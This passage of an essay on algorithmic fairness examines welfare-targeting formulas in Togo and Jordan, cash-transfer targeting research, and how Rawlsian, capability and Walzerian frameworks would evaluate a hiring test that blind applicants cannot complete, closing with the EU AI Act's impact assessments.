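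| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Workers in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
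| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

Togo could not have used the last three methods, because they require a full register of households. Of the methods it could have used, phone records did best in the rural programme and second best in the national simulation, but they still missed about half of the poorest people. The original rule missed more of the poorest people than a lottery would have.

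The rural figures are less certain than they look because Aiken and colleagues could not collect consumption data by telephone. They instead used a proxy means test to decide who counted as poor. That test captured about 48% of the variation in consumption, and they had trained the phone model to predict its results. The 53% is therefore the rate at which the phone model missed people whom the test, itself a proxy, classed as poor. In the national simulation, where consumption itself defined poverty, the phone method's advantage over choosing the poorest cantons fell from 14 percentage points to 2. Aiken and colleagues argue that phone data helps most when people live in similar places, and the gains did grow when they limited the national simulation to rural households.

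The phone method missed half of the poorest people in the national simulation. This is a prediction error, and such errors grow as data ages. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision (the share of selected people who were poor) fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over selecting people by area.

Many people were never ranked because they did not register. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If registration was independent of the model's errors, about 14 of every 100 poor people both registered and were selected (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). None of the three faults explains why the others did not register, and a better measure of poverty would not have reached them.

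The same gap limits the programme's fairness audit. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But the audit covered only households with phone records, and in rural Togo 33% of women own a phone, compared with 71% of men.

### Jordan's ranking of households

For *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews about Jordan's programme, 45 of them with people who had applied for aid. The complaints it recorded involve all three faults.

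Some concern prediction errors. The formula treats a higher electricity bill as a sign of a higher income, but a poor family may have a high bill because its flat is badly insulated or its fridge is old. The application form also rejected some truthful answers. A father of two who earned 250 dinars a month and spent about 460 could apply only after understating his expenses. Others overstated their income and could lose the benefit as a result, because the National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, uses the higher of the reported and predicted figures. The Fund replied that applicants may report expenses up to about 20% above their income, but this father's were about 84% above his.

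The formula also uses a bad proxy for household size, because it counts only Jordanian citizens. Jordanian men can pass their citizenship to a foreign wife and children, but women with foreign husbands usually can't. One woman with an Egyptian husband and four children had a family income of 300 dinars, or 50 per person. The formula treated her as living alone on 300 dinars, far above the cut-off.

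Counting all six people would correct that mistake, but the measure would still be too narrow for the family's situation. Her children have limited access to public services because they lack citizenship, which an income figure would not show. On Rawls's account, we cannot use money to identify the least advantaged when rights are this unequal. Household income also does not show who controls the money, and the programme pays the head of the household, usually the husband or father. Another interviewee worked in a plastics factory by day and as a photographer at night, and had postponed two semesters of business school. An income measure counts her extra earnings as a gain but leaves out her lost sleep and education.

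The World Bank, which helps to fund the programme, defends it as the most redistributive and cost-effective item in Jordan's budget, and estimates that the payments reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021. It also says that the formula has been revised several times, and that applicants can see their scores and the reasons for exclusion, and can complain if their data is wrong. The poverty estimate is good evidence that much of the money reaches poor people, but it does not identify the poor people the formula misses. The interviews show how mistakes happen but not how often, since more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022.

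The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) describes a plan to use the same national register for five more services, including health insurance, energy support and help for disabled people. A family with a wrong entry in the register could then lose several benefits at once.

Janz and Nimeh evaluated the programme's effects by comparing households just below the cut-off with similar ones just above it. By February 2024, heads of recipient households were more likely to have a job, usually an irregular one, and their children were more likely to be in school. However, recipient households reported less income, excluding the payments, than comparable households. Whether the programme looks helpful or harmful therefore depends on whether we judge it by schooling or by earned income.

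The gain in school enrolment disappeared when Janz and Nimeh used a different method and corrected data from September 2022, although there were still fewer dropouts. They also could not tell whether the programme had reduced poverty, because Jordan defines poverty by consumption, which the register doesn't record. They recommend simplifying the process by dropping the rule that takes the higher figure and ranking households on predicted income alone.

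### Many indicators and one measure

The National Aid Fund told Human Rights Watch that its formula used 57 indicators to measure "multi-dimensional poverty". A *multidimensional poverty measure* counts what people lack in several areas of life, and treats each lack as bad in itself. The best-known example is the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which uses a method by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. The index gives equal weight to health, education and living standards, and classes a household as poor if its deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight. An undernourished member counts for a sixth and a child out of school for another sixth, so a household with both is poor whatever its income.

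The index for a population is *H* × *A*, where *H* is the share of people who are poor and *A* is the average share of the weighted deprivations that poor people have. If 20% of people are poor and they have half of the weighted deprivations on average, the index is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If some poor households then get clean water but remain poor, *A* falls and so does the index.

Jordan's formula also uses many facts, but it combines them to predict one quantity and weights each fact by how well it predicts that quantity. Suppose one family has a predicted 130 dinars per person, an undernourished grandmother and a son who has left school to work. Another has a predicted 110 dinars per person, enough food and all its children in school. The second family has priority under Jordan's formula, but only the first counts as poor under the multidimensional measure. A measure that uses many indicators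 is therefore not necessarily broad.

A multidimensional measure requires someone to decide whether a child out of school counts for as much as an undernourished grandmother, which is the index problem again. An agency would also find it much harder to learn what the grandmother eats than to check a vehicle register.

### The case for a simple measure

These faults do not prove that a broader measure would have worked better. Togo could hardly have surveyed everyone's health, rights and working conditions during a pandemic. Its phone method was quick, used existing records, and found more of the rural poor than the alternatives then available.

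A formula can also be easier to check than an official's judgment, as long as the government publishes it. In 2023, the National Aid Fund refused to give Human Rights Watch its full list of indicators and weights, which it said were for internal use and constantly changing. Janz and Nimeh have since published a set of weights, which anyone can use to work out how owning an old car affects a family's chances of getting aid. Togo's model is much harder to check, because it turns complex patterns of phone use into a score. But people can adapt to a simple public rule. In one Jordanian village, an activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name so that the neighbours could qualify for aid.

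Ranking people by a rough measure can also be better than not ranking them. Aiken and colleagues considered a budget of $4 million for 154,238 people. Equal payments would be about $26 each, while paying only the poorest 29% would allow about $89 each. Assuming that an extra dollar does more good the poorer a person is, they found that every targeting method they simulated did better than equal payments, provided it paid a suitable share of the population.

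Human Rights Watch wants to replace the ranking with universal benefits for certain groups, such as children, disabled people and older people. A child benefit might require only a birth certificate. The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest package for Jordan would cost 280 million dinars in its first year and slightly more than 2% of national income by 2035. The National Aid Fund spent 240 million dinars in 2023. Much of this dispute is about whether the budget can grow. The case for ranking is strong if it can't, because paying everyone in a group would then mean paying each person less. A larger budget could let the government avoid many of the formula's mistakes, although it would still have to decide who counts as disabled.

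### The most deprived and those who gain most

Even an exact measure of who is worst off may not show where help would do the most good. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2025), the health-care algorithm relies on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. This could be false for a patient whose illness no longer responds to treatment.

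Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, tested the same assumption for cash aid in rural Kenya, using data on 4,749 households from an experiment that varied when each household received a grant. They trained a machine-learning model on facts that a proxy means test might use to predict how much each household would consume without the grant and how much the grant would add. They then compared the most deprived half of the households with the half that would gain most. The two halves could overlap. The most deprived half consumed 45% less per person, but the grant raised consumption 64% more in the half that gained most.

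Who should get the money depends on how much more a gain matters when it goes to a poorer household. Haushofer and colleagues represent this by a function *W* and choose recipients to maximise

Σ *W*(*Y* + *T*Δ)

where *Y* is a household's consumption without the grant, Δ is what the grant would add, and *T* is 1 if the household gets it and 0 if not. Suppose a grant would raise a widow's consumption from 100 to 110 and a shopkeeper's from 150 to 170. If *W* is the logarithm, the grant adds 0.095 for the widow and 0.125 for the shopkeeper, so he should get it. If *W*(*Y*) is −1/*Y*, which gives more weight to the poor, it adds 0.00091 for her and 0.00078 for him, so she should. Under maximin, she gets the grant however much more he would gain.

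In the published version, Haushofer and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing recipients by deprivation alone is attractive in this setting only if the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". This is a serious challenge to programmes that target only the poorest, but it comes from one programme in one region. The 2022 version mentions a study in Niger that found no such conflict.

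The result also depends on measuring gains in money. Middle-aged people more often headed the households that gained most, while the young and the old more often headed the most deprived ones. An old man who spends his grant on seeing a doctor may gain a lot without earning or owning any more. On an index of food security, the most deprived households seemed to gain more. Haushofer and colleagues attribute this to the index, which appears to record food per person and so makes the effect of a fixed grant look smaller in large households. When they used total food consumption instead, the conflict returned. They acknowledge that comparing people's capabilities might give different results.

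### When better prediction is worth its cost

An agency that misses many of the people it is looking for can pay for a better model or for enough staff to see more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out which adds more. They judge a system by the share of the worst-off people it finds. The share of the population that the agency can screen is α, and the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains is *R*². They then define the *prediction-access ratio* as

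(gain from a small increase in α) ÷ (gain from an equal increase in *R*²)

If the ratio is 2, a percentage point of extra screening finds twice as many of the worst-off as a percentage point of extra *R*². The agency should then expand screening unless the extra point of screening costs more than twice as much as the extra point of *R*².

In a simple statistical model, better prediction provably adds most when the existing model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency can screen about as many people as there are in the target group. Most systems in use fall between these cases, explaining roughly 20% of the variation, and for them screening more people usually adds more than improving prediction.

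They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long each would be unemployed. It explained 15% of the variation. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. For 1,000 new jobseekers, their results come to roughly this:

| Jobseekers screened | Long-term unemployed found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
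| 100 | 42 |
| 250 | 84 |
| 400 | 113 |

An employment office with room for 150 people would therefore need to screen about 250 more to find three quarters of those it was looking for.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree that uses at most four questions about each person. It found only 1–8% fewer of the people at risk, and the office could make up the difference by screening more people. The tree fits on a sheet of paper, so caseworkers can explain it to jobseekers. When a complex model adds this little, a simple one that everyone can read may well be better.

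These calculations assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job advice, but less so for a home visit by an official who inspects the family's possessions. The calculations also assume that the measure being predicted reflects need. Even a perfect predictor of medical costs would have led the care programme to pass over black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose. Screening more people gives an agency some protection against a bad measure as well as a bad prediction. A nurse who meets 400 patients instead of 100 may discover that someone with low medical bills is very ill, but this helps the patient only if the programme lets her act on what she finds.

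## Evaluating one automated decision by several goods

Employers, like aid agencies, use software to decide whom to consider more closely. Job platforms search résumés for promising candidates and send them timed tests of relevant skills. Lundgard uses such a platform as one of his two main cases because disabled people are much less likely to have a job. In 2018, 19% of disabled adults in the United States had jobs, compared with 66% of other adults. Age explains part of this gap, since disabled adults are older on average and more of them have retired. Hiring software can copy human prejudice, although its supporters argue that it removes it. In 2018, Amazon abandoned a model trained on ten years of résumés after finding it biased against women.

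Suppose a company uses a platform to hire payroll clerks. It gets 10,000 applicants, of whom 400 are blind and use a *screen reader*, software that reads a page aloud or converts it to braille. These 400 are as qualified as the other applicants, and the platform sends a 30-minute test to half of each group. But the on-screen timer keeps interrupting the screen reader, and some questions rely on charts with no text description, so many blind applicants cannot finish.

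| | Screen-reader users | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 9,600 |
| Tests sent | 200 | 4,800 |
| Tests completed | 80 | 4,560 |
| People hired | 8 | 456 |
| Average starting pay of people hired | $41,000 | $41,000 |

The platform passes a check on the number of tests, because half of each group got one. It also passes a check on pay, because the company pays new clerks from both groups the same on average. Yet 9.5% of the other applicants who got a test also got a job, compared with 4% of the screen-reader users. The company hired one in ten of those who finished the test from each group, so the difference comes entirely from how many in each group could finish it.

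Sending more tests to screen-reader users would not solve the problem. If the platform sent the test to all 400 of them, 160 would finish and the company would hire 16, but they would need 19 jobs to match the other applicants' success rate. Comparing the accuracy of the test's predictions would not reveal the problem, because the company never learns how well the people who couldn't finish would have done the job.

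### The test judged by primary goods

Rawls's list of primary goods gives us five things to ask about. For each, we need an indicator that an outsider could observe.

The first good is rights, and here we have to extend Rawls's list, because his basic liberties do not include a right to know that software is scoring a test or a right to challenge the score. We could measure the first by the share of applicants who get a clear notice before they start, and the second by the share of challenges that a person decides within a week. A platform that notifies everyone but handles challenges with a form that automatically sends back the same score would do well on notice and get zero on challenges. For privacy, we could check how long the platform keeps webcam recordings of people taking the test.

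Privacy can conflict with the other checks. To compare completion rates, the platform has to know who uses a screen reader, which reveals a disability. It could delete that information, an approach called "fairness through blindness", but then nobody could calculate the 40% completion rate. A better solution is to examine the test instead of the applicants. The platform could pay ten screen-reader users to try it and check it against web accessibility guidelines.

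The second good is opportunity, and its main indicator is the completion rate, which is 40% for screen-reader users and 95% for the others. We should also check whether scores predict job performance equally well in both groups. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* explains that even *formal* equality of opportunity, which only requires that the best-qualified person get the job, seems to demand this. Its example is the SAT, an American university entrance test, which overstates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation. The payroll test understates the skill of screen-reader users because it partly measures how well someone built the web page. Extra time may not be the right remedy. As Lundgard notes, screen-reader users can take longer to navigate a website but read text much faster than sighted people, and extra time doesn't help them read a chart that has no description.

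Being turned down for a job also affects later opportunities. The clerks the company hires gain experience, and the next employer can reject the others for lacking it. Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering" because the second decision looks fair if we ignore the first.

The third good is the powers of office. The important question here is who can overrule the system, and we can check this by counting how often recruiters changed a result last year. If company policy lets recruiters overrule any score but their software shows them only the people who passed, they have formal authority that they never use. Measuring this good by overrides stretches Rawls's idea, since he counts such powers as goods for the people who hold them. The number of screen-reader users who go on to run a payroll team is an indicator closer to his meaning.

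For income, the average pay of people hired is a poor indicator because it leaves out 192 of the 200 screen-reader users who got a test. If we count everyone who got a test, the expected starting pay from this job is $1,640 for a screen-reader user (4% of $41,000) and $3,895 for anyone else.

The last good is the social bases of self-respect. Rawls later wrote that lacking the opportunity for meaningful work is destructive of citizens' self-respect, so a barrier to jobs affects this good directly. Earlier writers who applied his theory to information technology had mostly asked who has access to information. Hoffmann (2016), in *Privacy, Intellectual Freedom, and Self-Respect*, presents self-respect as a value that librarians and other information professionals can use in their work. She warns that adopting new technology uncritically risks further marginalising people who cannot navigate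 complex, opaque systems of data collection. One of her cases is a 2009 controversy in which Amazon dropped thousands of books, many with gay or lesbian themes, from its sales rankings.

A blind applicant whose software cannot read the test is in a similar position. We can check whether she receives the message "You did not complete the test" or an acknowledgment that the test did not work with her software. We can also check whether the platform offers an accessible version to everyone on the first page, or only to people who write in to explain their disability. These indicators describe how an institution treats people, so they fit Rawls's decision to count the bases of self-respect rather than self-respect itself. They could still miss something that applicants would mention if asked.

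### What comes first

Rawls's lexical priority turns the first items on this list into requirements. Suppose the platform considers three new designs:

| Design | A person decides challenges | Completion rate (screen-reader users / others) | Expected money per screen-reader user tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | no | 95% / 95% | $3,895 |
| With appeals | yes | 95% / 95% | $3,800 |
| With compensation | yes | 60% / 95% | $4,460 |

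In the design with appeals, the company covers the cost of appeals by lowering the starting salary to $40,000. In the design with compensation, every screen-reader user who gets a test also gets $2,000. If we put rights first and opportunity second, we reject the automated design because of rights, then the design with compensation because of opportunity. That leaves the design with appeals, although it gives screen-reader users the least money. A weighted sum would rank the design with compensation first if the payment were large enough.

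Lexical priority, taken literally, is too strict for indicators like these. A platform that decided 96% of challenges on time would rank above one that decided 95%, however much worse it was for jobs and pay. A more sensible rule would set a minimum, say 90%, and give no priority to improvements beyond it. This resembles Rawls's demand for a "fully adequate" scheme of liberties, though someone still has to choose the minimum.

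It also uses an order that Rawls justified for a society's basic structure. Someone who cannot appeal against a test score may still be an equal citizen, unlike someone who cannot vote, so we need a separate reason to put appeals first. One good reason is that appeals help people discover the other failures, such as the problem with the timer, which may go unfixed if nobody reads complaints about it.

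*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies Rawls more directly. Gabriel argues that the basic structure is made up of sociotechnical systems, which combine people, rules and machines, and that AI increasingly shapes how these systems work. He concludes that AI used in the basic structure must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. The argument is persuasive for a platform that handles hiring for most of a country's office jobs, but less so for a test that one company uses to hire a few clerks.

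### Lundgard's five steps

A capability evaluation starts from what applicants need to be able to do. Lundgard adapts a five-step procedure from Colleen Murphy and Paolo Gardoni:

1. Work with the people whom the system affects to choose the relevant capabilities.
2. Choose one or more indicators for each capability.
3. Convert each indicator to a score from 0 (minimum achievement) to 1 (maximum).
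4. Combine the scores, for example by averaging them.
5. Redesign and re-evaluate the system until everyone affected reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline.

The first step must include screen-reader users, and Lundgard stresses that a majority should not simply outvote them. The capabilities he suggests for this case include completing the test and communicating with a human recruiter. He also discusses two capabilities from Nussbaum's general list that opaque decisions can weaken. One is practical reason, since people who don't know why they failed will find it hard to plan their next application. The other is control over one's environment, which people lose if they cannot contest the outcome.

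Suppose the participants choose these four capabilities and the platform gets these scores:

| Capability | Indicator | Screen-reader users | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the test | Share who submit it | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Reach a recruiter | Share who get an answer within two days | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Plan the next application | Share who can say why they failed or passed | 0.90 | 0.75 |
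| Contest the result | Share of challenges that a person decides within a week | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The screen-reader users score higher on the last three capabilities because, in this version of the case, the platform has set up a helpline for disabled applicants. The helpline makes up for the unusable test in the average, which is 0.80 for both groups. Both groups pass if a baseline of 0.70 applies to the average, but the screen-reader users fail on the first capability if it applies to each capability separately.

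Lundgard lists the averaging step before the baseline step and doesn't specify which scores the baseline applies to. The example suggests applying it to each capability's score before averaging. The results for the two groups also have to stay separate, because the combined completion rate for all 5,000 people who got the test is 93%, which looks excellent.

Changing the formula helps only a little. Since 2010, the United Nations' Human Development Index has used a *geometric mean*, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a very low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. With four scores, we take the fourth root, which gives 0.75 for the screen-reader users and 0.80 for the others. The gap is now visible, but both groups still pass.

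Step 3 is optional in Lundgard's version because written testimony may be more useful than a number. For example, an engineer would know what to repair after reading an applicant's complaint that the timer moved her back to the top of the page every ten seconds, but not after seeing a score of 0.40.

Lundgard limits the procedure to problems that the system causes or relates to, so it would not require the platform to make up for a shortage of braille textbooks in schools. But the participants may consider wider effects when they choose capabilities, and could conclude that nobody should build the system.

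### Walzer's separate standards

Both evaluations so far put several goods side by side. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argues instead that each good should be distributed by its own standard, which depends on what the good means to a community. If a community sees health care as something for those who need it, for example, a hospital should not treat the rich first. Walzer calls it *tyranny* when one good improperly determines who gets another, as when money buys medical treatment or political power. He calls his ideal *complex equality*.

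Wielinga, in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, turns this into four questions for an algorithm:

1. What goods is it distributing?
2. By what standard should each be distributed?
3. What parts of society do the distributors and recipients represent?
4. What standard does the algorithm actually apply?

For the payroll test, the main good is a job, and the proper standard is the ability to do payroll work. The test actually measures the ability to do payroll work while using a badly built web page. We can see this mismatch without giving either ability a weight. If the platform also sold practice tests for $200, money would influence who got the jobs. Walzer allows some goods to influence how others are distributed, as when jobs are given partly on the basis of education, so we would have to ask whether practice makes people better clerks or only better at the test.

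The third question is who makes the decision and about whom. A government that used an algorithm to assign romantic partners would be acting outside its proper role, however accurate the matches were. An agency could use a reasonable standard for detecting fraud but apply it only in poor neighbourhoods.

Wielinga thinks these answers can help us choose between fairness metrics. For example, an algorithm might flag people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. If benefits should be distributed according to need, wrongly withholding them is a very serious harm, so we should keep wrongful flags as rare as possible for everyone and, as an approximation, equally common across groups.

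Walzer's approach has no separate place for disability, which is a particular weakness in our case. Wielinga admits that disability, like race or gender, is not a social good. We can still use the approach to condemn the test, because being sighted is not a plausible requirement for a payroll clerk, but it does not prompt us to ask about screen readers. The list of goods is also open-ended, and people in large, diverse societies may not agree on what a good means. If the platform can fix only one failure this year, it can use Rawls's ordering to choose which, but not Walzer's separate standards.

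### Sensitivity, publicity and cost

In this case, the primary goods and capability evaluations both reveal the problem, and both use the same completion rate. The primary goods evaluation reveals it only because we chose completion as the indicator of opportunity. If we had counted tests received, opportunity would have looked equal. The choice of indicator can therefore matter more than the choice between primary goods and capabilities.

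The two evaluations can give different results for an applicant with unusual needs, as resource and capability measures did for the ramp that was too steep for Dana. Suppose the platform makes the test meet every published accessibility guideline, but a deaf and blind woman still cannot finish it because her braille display is slow. Only the capability evaluation is sure to record this as a failure.

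The primary goods evaluation does better on publicity. Applicants can compare platforms that all report on the same five goods with the same indicators, but if each platform's participants choose their own capabilities, a score of 0.80 on one platform may mean something different from 0.80 on another. Lundgard replies that we could either accept a less strict standard of publicity in exchange for improving people's capabilities, or regard a democratic process as itself a kind of publicity. The second reply works better for people who took part in the process than for an applicant who did not.

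The cost depends on how much consultation we want. Paying eight screen-reader users $50 an hour for a two-hour trial costs $800. A panel of 24 people who meet for 16 hours at the same rate costs $19,200, or $3.84 for each of the 5,000 tests sent. Lundgard answers complaints about cost by pointing out that machine learning is a highly funded and profitable field. That is a good answer for a large platform, but not for a charity with two staff. The charity could still afford the $800 trial, and the users would probably find the problems with the timer and the charts.

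### Vagueness, manipulation and responsibility

Critics can also object that terms such as "opportunity" and "self-respect" are too vague to test. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest first asking why we value the concept and choosing a specific interpretation, or *conception*, that serves that purpose in the setting. We then turn the conception into a metric. For the payroll test, the concept is fair opportunity, a suitable conception is that equally skilled applicants are equally able to show their skill, and the metric is the completion rate among equally skilled applicants. Critics can dispute either step, so the evaluation is less vague than a general promise to be fair.

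These choices are necessary even when evaluators report every available metric. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable, and that doing so requires knowing which metrics matter most.

A broader evaluation gives a company more ways to manipulate the result. Suppose it scores waiting times from 1 for an immediate answer to 0 for an answer after ten days. An average wait of two days scores 0.80. If the company redefines the worst case as thirty days, the same wait scores 0.93. It can also publish only the indicators on which it does well. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare this selective reporting to greenwashing, where companies with poor environmental records disclose flattering figures. Both tactics would be harder if the company had to publish its indicators, scales and baselines before collecting the results.

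Manipulation can also affect the choice of participants. Lundgard acknowledges the danger of "participatory theater", in which an institution consults people without giving them any influence. Participants may also have adaptive preferences. A blind applicant who has met many broken websites may think it unrealistic to ask for a test she can finish without help. Robeyns replies that the capability approach is flexible enough to include theories about power. A careful organiser can therefore deal with the problem, but this flexibility doesn't give a company a reason to choose one. An outside body could choose the participants instead.

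The objection about responsibility is partly right. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* describes Bernard Williams's example of a society in which any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. A hiring platform cannot correct such a difference in upbringing by the time it sends out a test.

But the platform chose the timer and the charts, and the company chose to use the test. The law already assigns some responsibility of this kind to private firms. In 2019, Domino's Pizza asked the US Supreme Court to rule that federal disability law did not require it to make its website accessible to blind customers, and the court declined to hear the case. We can therefore hold the platform responsible for making the test accessible, the company for hearing appeals, and the government for education. An evaluation can report on all three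 without blaming the platform for everything.

### Impact assessments in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to assess how an AI system could affect people's rights. It applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk, which include software for analysing CVs, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) notes. Under Article 27, as adopted in 2024, certain users of these systems must complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. They have to describe:

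- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms it could cause them
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the harms occur, including how they will handle complaints

The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the payroll test would have to complete an assessment, but an ordinary private company would not, even though its applicants would face the same barrier.

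Several of these items match the primary goods evaluation, especially the questions about complaints and who can overrule the system. But Article 27 sets no minimum completion rate and does not rank the harms. The Act encourages organisations to involve the affected groups where appropriate, whereas Lundgard's procedure requires their involvement. For publicity, the 2024 text requires public authorities to put a summary of their findings in an EU database.

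The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Under the amended rules, a system already on the market before they apply can stay there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. This could give the platform a reason to postpone a major redesign, even one that would help screen-reader users. The 2024 Act set a deadline of August 2030 for older systems used by public authorities.

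Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and include "greater allowances" for Article 27 assessments. They also give organisations more legal room to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. That could help a platform that can compare completion rates only if it knows who uses a screen reader.

The duty does not yet apply, so there is no record of how well Article 27 assessments work. The closest evidence comes from voluntary methods. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss one called Z-Inspection, which a group of experts used to assess software that recognises cardiac arrests in emergency calls. The experts identified the people affected and their values, then worked through scenarios to find ethical, technical and legal problems. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp object that the method lacks guidance on how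 experts should justify their choice of metrics. Two panels could therefore reach different conclusions about the payroll test if one counted tests sent and the other counted tests completed.

An assessment can also miss people who never use the system. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of navigation apps, which searched for the fastest route for each driver. The apps sent a lot of traffic through residential streets and made the average journey longer, and nobody addressed the problem for years. A survey of driver satisfaction would have missed the residents. For the same reason, an assessment of the hiring platform should include the 5,000 applicants who never received a test.
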